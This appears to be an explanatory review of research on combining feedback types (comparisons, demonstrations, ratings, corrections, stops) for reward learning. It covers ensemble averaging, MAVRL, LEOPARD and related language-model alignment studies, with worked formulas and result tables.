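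Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared how far different types of feedback narrow down the possible rewards. They assumed that feedback contains no errors and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose there are two features, with weights w₁ and w₂. A comparison might show that w₁ is at least as large as w₂, which rules out half of the possible directions for (w₁, w₂). A demonstration is chosen over every alternative from the same starting state, so it can provide several such constraints at once. If a demonstration showed both that w₁ is at least as large as w₂ and that it is at most twice w₂, only about 5% of the directions would remain.

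Larian and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons narrow the reward more than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. Every constraint from the other types is equivalent to a comparison between two particular paths, so a full set of comparisons includes them all. It also includes constraints that the others lack. For instance, demonstrations never show which of two bad paths is worse. The proof that comparisons are strictly better assumes that at least one of these extra constraints narrows the reward further.

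With only five pieces of feedback of each type, the order changed, and demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, followed by comparisons. In a small grid world with two features, demonstrations stayed ahead at every budget tested from 1 to 20, though comparisons came close from about 15.

But narrowing the reward further doesn't always produce a better agent. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers outcome A to B and B to C. An agent that wrongly learns that C is better than B will still choose A, so the error is harmless until A becomes unavailable. A full set of comparisons would rule out this kind of error, which Larian and colleagues' demonstrations don't do. Metz and colleagues tested their agents in the same environments the feedback came from, where such errors matter less.

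The choice of what to ask also matters. In a grid world with lava, Larian and colleagues found that randomly chosen emergency stops were more informative than randomly chosen comparisons, because random pairs of paths rarely differed in whether they touched lava. In a simpler grid world, when an algorithm chose both the layouts and the feedback, every feedback type produced agents that lost no reward on new layouts. Metz and colleagues left out near-ties but didn't otherwise select comparisons for how informative they would be.

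The 2025 study probably understates what demonstrations can do, because it compared each one only with random behaviour. Many rewards would rank a walking robot above a flailing one, so such a comparison rules out few of them. Baur and colleagues instead compared the demonstrator's action at each step with the other actions available in that state, so a 50-step demonstration would provide 50 choices. This may help explain why one demonstration did better than 64 comparisons in two of their three grid worlds.

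## Does combining feedback types beat using one?

Combining feedback types can train better agents than any single type, but not reliably, and in most tests the combination also received more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues gave every mix the same total amount of feedback, all four of their types together did worse than the best pair in each of three grid worlds.

### Averaging six reward models

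Metz and colleagues combined the feedback types after training, using the six reward models from the single-type experiments. Each model predicts a reward at every step, but the predictions are on different scales. In the earlier example, a rating model predicts about 0.18 for a step where a description model predicts about 1.8, so a plain average would mostly reflect the description model's prediction. The software therefore standardises each model's predictions by subtracting their running mean and dividing by their running standard deviation. A standardised reward of 1.0 is one standard deviation above what that model usually predicts.

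The simpler of two ensembles averages the six standardised rewards. The other gives more weight to models that seem more certain. It measures uncertainty by σ, the standard deviation of the predictions from a model's four sub-networks. If model i predicts μᵢ with deviation σᵢ, then

combined reward = Σ (μᵢ/σᵢ) / Σ (1/σᵢ)

Suppose one model predicts 1.0 with a deviation of 0.1 and another predicts −0.5 with a deviation of 0.4. The plain average is 0.25. The weights are 1/0.1 = 10 and 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the weighted reward is (10 − 1.25)/12.5 = 0.70.

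These weights can be misleading because four sub-networks trained on the same labels can all make the same mistake, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty estimates may be poorly calibrated. They also don't specify whether the software rescales the deviations along with the predictions. If it doesn't, a rating model would get extra weight just because its numbers are small.

In HalfCheetah, the ensemble did as well as the best single type and much better than the average single type. That would be useful in practice, because a developer who can't see the true reward doesn't know which single type is best. In Walker2d, the ensemble was at or below the average, so picking a type at random would have worked about as well. The ensemble also used six sets of labels, while each single-type agent used one. Even the HalfCheetah result therefore doesn't show that variety helped,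 since six times as many comparisons might have done the same.

The preliminary half-cheetah trials mentioned earlier had looked more promising. Every pair of types without corrections trained better agents than either type alone, and some pairs came close to the experts. Corrections were the weakest single type in these trials, and groups of three also did much better without them. A group of four that included corrections did relatively poorly.

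The setup was easier in an important way because the feedback applied to single steps, so the reward model didn't have to infer which of 50 steps had earned a score. The trials also used five feedback types and an older version of the environment. Metz and colleagues conclude that a well-chosen subset may beat the full ensemble. But they identified corrections as the type to drop by looking at the agents' true scores, which a developer wouldn't have.

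### Why averaging can fail

Reward shaping, which changes the reward for each step but not the best policy, should do little harm in a plain average. In the earlier example of a robot three squares from its goal, the direct route earned −1, −1 and 10 under the true reward and 5, 5 and −2 under the shaped one, a total of 8 in both cases. The averages are 2, 2 and 4, which also add up to 8, and the total for every other route to the goal is also unchanged.

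This can fail when the weights change from step to step. In the same example, a step forward from the start earns −1 under the true reward and 5 under the shaped one, while the step back earns −1 and −7. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points under either reward. But if an ensemble puts 80% of the weight on the shaped reward for the step forward and 80% on the true reward for the step back, the two steps earn 3.8 and −2.2. That is a net gain of 1.6, so the robot can keep collecting points by pacing back and forth and never go to the goal. Metz and colleagues did not test for this problem, which would affect only their uncertainty-weighted ensemble.

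A plain average also includes each model's real errors. A model trained on demonstrations may give arbitrary rewards in states the demonstrator never visited, and the average gives those rewards the same weight as rewards from a model with good data there.

### Training one reward model on everything

Baur and colleagues' method, MAVRL, trains a single reward model on all the feedback at once. For each state and action, a neural network predicts the mean and variance of a bell curve of possible rewards. Each feedback type has its own likelihood, a formula for how probable a piece of feedback is if a given reward is the true one. Training draws rewards from the bell curves, calculates how probable the feedback is under those rewards, and adjusts the network to raise that probability.

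Comparisons use the Bradley-Terry model. For demonstrations, the probability of each action depends on Q(s, a), the best return the agent could still get after taking action a in state s:

P(a in state s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over every action b available in that state. A second network estimates Q, and an extra term in training keeps its estimates consistent with the predicted rewards.

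For ratings, the model learns cutpoints that divide returns into categories. If a rating of 3 covers returns from 1 to 3 and a segment's predicted return is 2, the probability of a rating of 3 is F(3 − 2) − F(1 − 2), where F(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). That is 0.73 − 0.27, or 0.46.

The fourth type is a stop, where a person halts the agent because it has made too many mistakes. At each step, the model adds up how much worse the agent's actions have been than the best available ones, giving older mistakes less weight. If this total is D, the chance of a stop is 1 − exp(−λD), where λ sets how strict the person is. With λ at 1, a total of 0.5 gives a 39% chance of a stop and a total of 2 gives 86%. A segment that ends without a stop is also evidence about the reward.

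The training objective adds up the logarithms of all these probabilities, the consistency term, and a term that keeps the bell curves close to a standard starting curve. Nobody has to decide directly how much a demonstration should count relative to a comparison, but someone still has to set or estimate the noise values, which have much the same effect. A higher β for demonstrations, for example, makes each one count for more. In the main experiments, the learner had well-specified noise values, which it wouldn't have with real people.

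Maps of the learned rewards in a grid world show why the types might complement each other. Demonstrations made the reward clear along the expert's path but left large areas uncertain. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but sometimes gave high rewards to squares that the agent only passed through often. Ratings identified little besides the goal, while stops identified the bad areas.

As before, 100 is roughly the score of an agent trained on the true reward:

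| Task | Best single type | Separate models, averaged | MAVRL with all four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world with rare rewards | 95.0 (demonstrations) | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid world with a cliff | 84.1 (stops) | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid world with a trap | 78.3 (comparisons) | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 59.9 | 93.5 |

Averaging separate reward models did worse than using the best single feedback type in all four tasks, by more than 50 points in LunarLander. MAVRL beat averaging in all of them, which is good evidence for learning one shared reward. In the grid worlds, MAVRL did about as well as or better than a Bayesian method, and it trained a reward model in under 5 seconds, while the Bayesian method took about 155. But in LunarLander, adding three more feedback types to the demonstrations made the agents perform worse.

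### What happens when the total is equal?

The comparison with single types is uneven because MAVRL was trained on the combined feedback of all the single-type models. In the grid worlds, MAVRL had 385 pieces of feedback (1 demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops), while the model trained on comparisons had 64.

Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second test that fixed the total for every mix at 256 pieces of feedback for LunarLander and 64 for each of the other tasks. They used an automated search to try 125 to 200 configurations per mix and find a good split between feedback types and good training settings.

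| Task | Best single type | Best pair | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world with rare rewards | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 (demonstrations and ratings) | 52.9 |
| Grid world with a cliff | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 (demonstrations and ratings) | 61.9 |
| Grid world with a trap | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 (comparisons and ratings) | 46.3 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 (demonstrations and ratings) | 112.4 |

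Most of the advantage of using all four feedback types disappeared. The four together did much worse than the best single type in two of the grid worlds and matched it in the third. Acrobot and CartPole don't help show whether combining types is better, because nearly every mix scored close to 100. The best evidence that types complement each other comes from the grid world with a cliff, where demonstrations and ratings together scored 99.1 and neither alone scored above 62.

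These results don't show that four types are inherently worse than two. A four-type mix could come close to any pair by giving the other two types almost no feedback, so the low scores partly reflect that the search didn't find such a split. The split and settings mattered enough in LunarLander that all four types scored 112.4 with 256 pieces of feedback, but only 93.5 with 800 in the main experiment. The search also used the agents' returns on the true reward to evaluate each configuration, so a developer working with real people couldn't run it in the same way.

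Some of the scores are also hard to explain. In the grid world with a cliff, demonstrations alone scored 80.4 in the main experiment, which used a single demonstration, but 45.4 in the equal-budget test, which allowed more than one. Standard errors of around 10 points were common in the grid worlds. Giving the same number of pieces of feedback of each type doesn't necessarily take the same effort.

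### When one type is wrong

Combining feedback types might still be worthwhile in case one type is unreliable. In the grid worlds, Baur and colleagues corrupted one type at a time while the learner continued to treat it as reliable. For comparisons, they simulated people with a rationality coefficient of 0.01, who choose almost at random, while the learner assumed a coefficient of 5. For demonstrations, the true coefficient was 0.1 and the learner assumed 10.

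Agents that used all four feedback types mostly still performed well when one type was corrupted. In the grid world with a cliff, their score stayed at 100 when either ratings or stops were wrong, and fell only to 90.3 when comparisons were wrong. With corrupted comparisons alone, the score was 46.9. The other two grid worlds gave similar results.

Demonstrations were the exception. Corrupting them cut the score of the full mix from 100 to 38.1 in the grid world with a cliff, from 100 to 50.0 in the one with rare rewards, and from 95.3 to 73.0 in the one with a trap. One likely reason is that the learner weights demonstrations heavily. If a demonstrator picks an action that is worse by one point, the penalty is about 10 under the assumed coefficient of 10, while a comparison with the same gap and a coefficient of 5 gives about 5. The learner will so distort the reward more to fit a bad demonstration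 than a bad comparison. A single demonstration also contains many actions.

After training the reward models, Baur and colleagues also changed the environments and trained new agents. As they made actions in the grid worlds more random, agents trained on all four feedback types lost less performance than those trained on a single type. In LunarLander with stronger gravity and wind, the full mix and demonstrations alone both held up much better than behavioural cloning.

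### Treating feedback as partial orderings

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, a method that converts all feedback into partial orderings, which rank some stretches of behaviour above others without ranking everything. A comparison ranks one stretch above another. A demonstration ranks above everything the agent has done, and a negative demonstration, an example of what not to do, ranks below everything the agent has done. People can also rank demonstrations against each other.

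The reward model then treats each item as a choice from a set of that item and everything ranked below it. Suppose a demonstration has a predicted return of 3, and the agent's two attempts have predicted returns of 1 and 0. The probability of choosing the demonstration is exp(3) / [exp(3) + exp(1) + exp(0)], or 0.84.

LEOPARD alternates between training the reward model and training the agent, so it compares each demonstration with better and better attempts by the agent. Metz and colleagues compared demonstrations only with random behaviour. However, if the agent outdoes the demonstrator, LEOPARD still ranks the agent's behaviour below the demonstration.

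Brown and colleagues tested it with simulated feedback in four environments, using 16 random seeds for each condition. They first found an amount of comparisons, and an amount of demonstrations, that gave moderately good results alone. The mixes then used a share of each amount, for example half the comparisons and half the demonstrations. This roughly matches the budgets by how useful the feedback is, which is arguably fairer than counting pieces. The final true scores were:

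| Feedback | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Positive and negative demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

No mix of feedback types was best in every environment. Comparisons with demonstrations did consistently well, but their 630-point lead over demonstrations alone in HalfCheetah is uncertain, because the standard errors were 386 and 555. The Cliff Walking scores are even less certain, because Brown and colleagues left out runs with extreme losses, including 2 of the 16 that combined comparisons with demonstrations. They call the mix of all three types the best in Cliff Walking, but positive and negative demonstrations had the best final score.

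LEOPARD easily beat the usual approach of training on demonstrations first and comparisons second, but that approach was a weak baseline. Its first stage alone, with the full amount of demonstrations and no comparisons, did better than both stages together in all four environments. The first stage scored 1,790 in HalfCheetah and 1,780 in Ant, while the two-stage version scored 1,540 and −766 with its best settings. LEOPARD could also use rankings of the demonstrations, which the older methods couldn't.

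### Does it work for language models?

The six-type ensemble, MAVRL and LEOPARD have been tested only on simulated control tasks and grid worlds. Other researchers have combined two or three types of feedback for language models, with mostly modest gains.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest test of ratings against comparisons. Human annotators rated two answers to the same prompt and also chose between them, which gave about 7,000 usable pairs. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, a model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 and the best model trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons gave 93.7, and a further extrapolation step raised this to 94.1. The two types carried somewhat different information, since annotators consistently preferred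 one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

Demonstrations have also helped on the same benchmark. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) proposed a single objective that fits a reward model and a language model to both demonstrations and comparisons. In tests in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model trained this way averaged 72.63%, against 71.15% for one trained on comparisons alone. Almost all of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.22% to 76.75%, while accuracy on difficult chat questions fell slightly. The demonstrations were an extra dataset, so the test doesn't show whether the gain came from adding a second feedback type or from having more data.

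Both of these results measure the accuracy of reward models, but a more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better language model. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, tested the language model itself. They had GPT-3.5 critique answers from a small model, Vicuna-7B, improve them, or choose between two of them. They converted all three types of feedback into comparisons, for instance by pairing an improved answer with the original.

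One paper's method picks the feedback type according to how uncertain the language model Vicuna is about its answer. It uses critiques for the least uncertain third of prompts, improved answers for the middle third and comparisons for the most uncertain third. After reinforcement learning, GPT-4 gave the resulting model's answers an average score of 3.96, against 3.83 when training used comparisons alone. Two other mixes, labelled "Random" and "Full", scored only 3.69 and 3.56. The ranking was the same with a second training method, so the benefit seems to depend on matching the feedback type to the prompt. An AI model gave all the feedback, and people may be good at giving different types.

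The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) found that most large-scale training still relies mainly on comparisons. Developers often reduce richer feedback, such as written critiques, to a score or a choice between two answers, which loses information. The survey also analysed a dataset in which annotators gave choices, scores and written comments. An annotator's choice provided most of the information needed to predict which answer the majority preferred, and scores and comments added little.

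That result favours comparisons almost by design, because the majority preference is built from choices. Comments were much more useful for predicting how strongly an annotator preferred an answer. According to the survey, the value of each type depends on the goal, and a choice between two answers is not enough to find the faulty step in a chain of reasoning. The survey also lists as underexplored the question of which type suits a given task and annotation budget.
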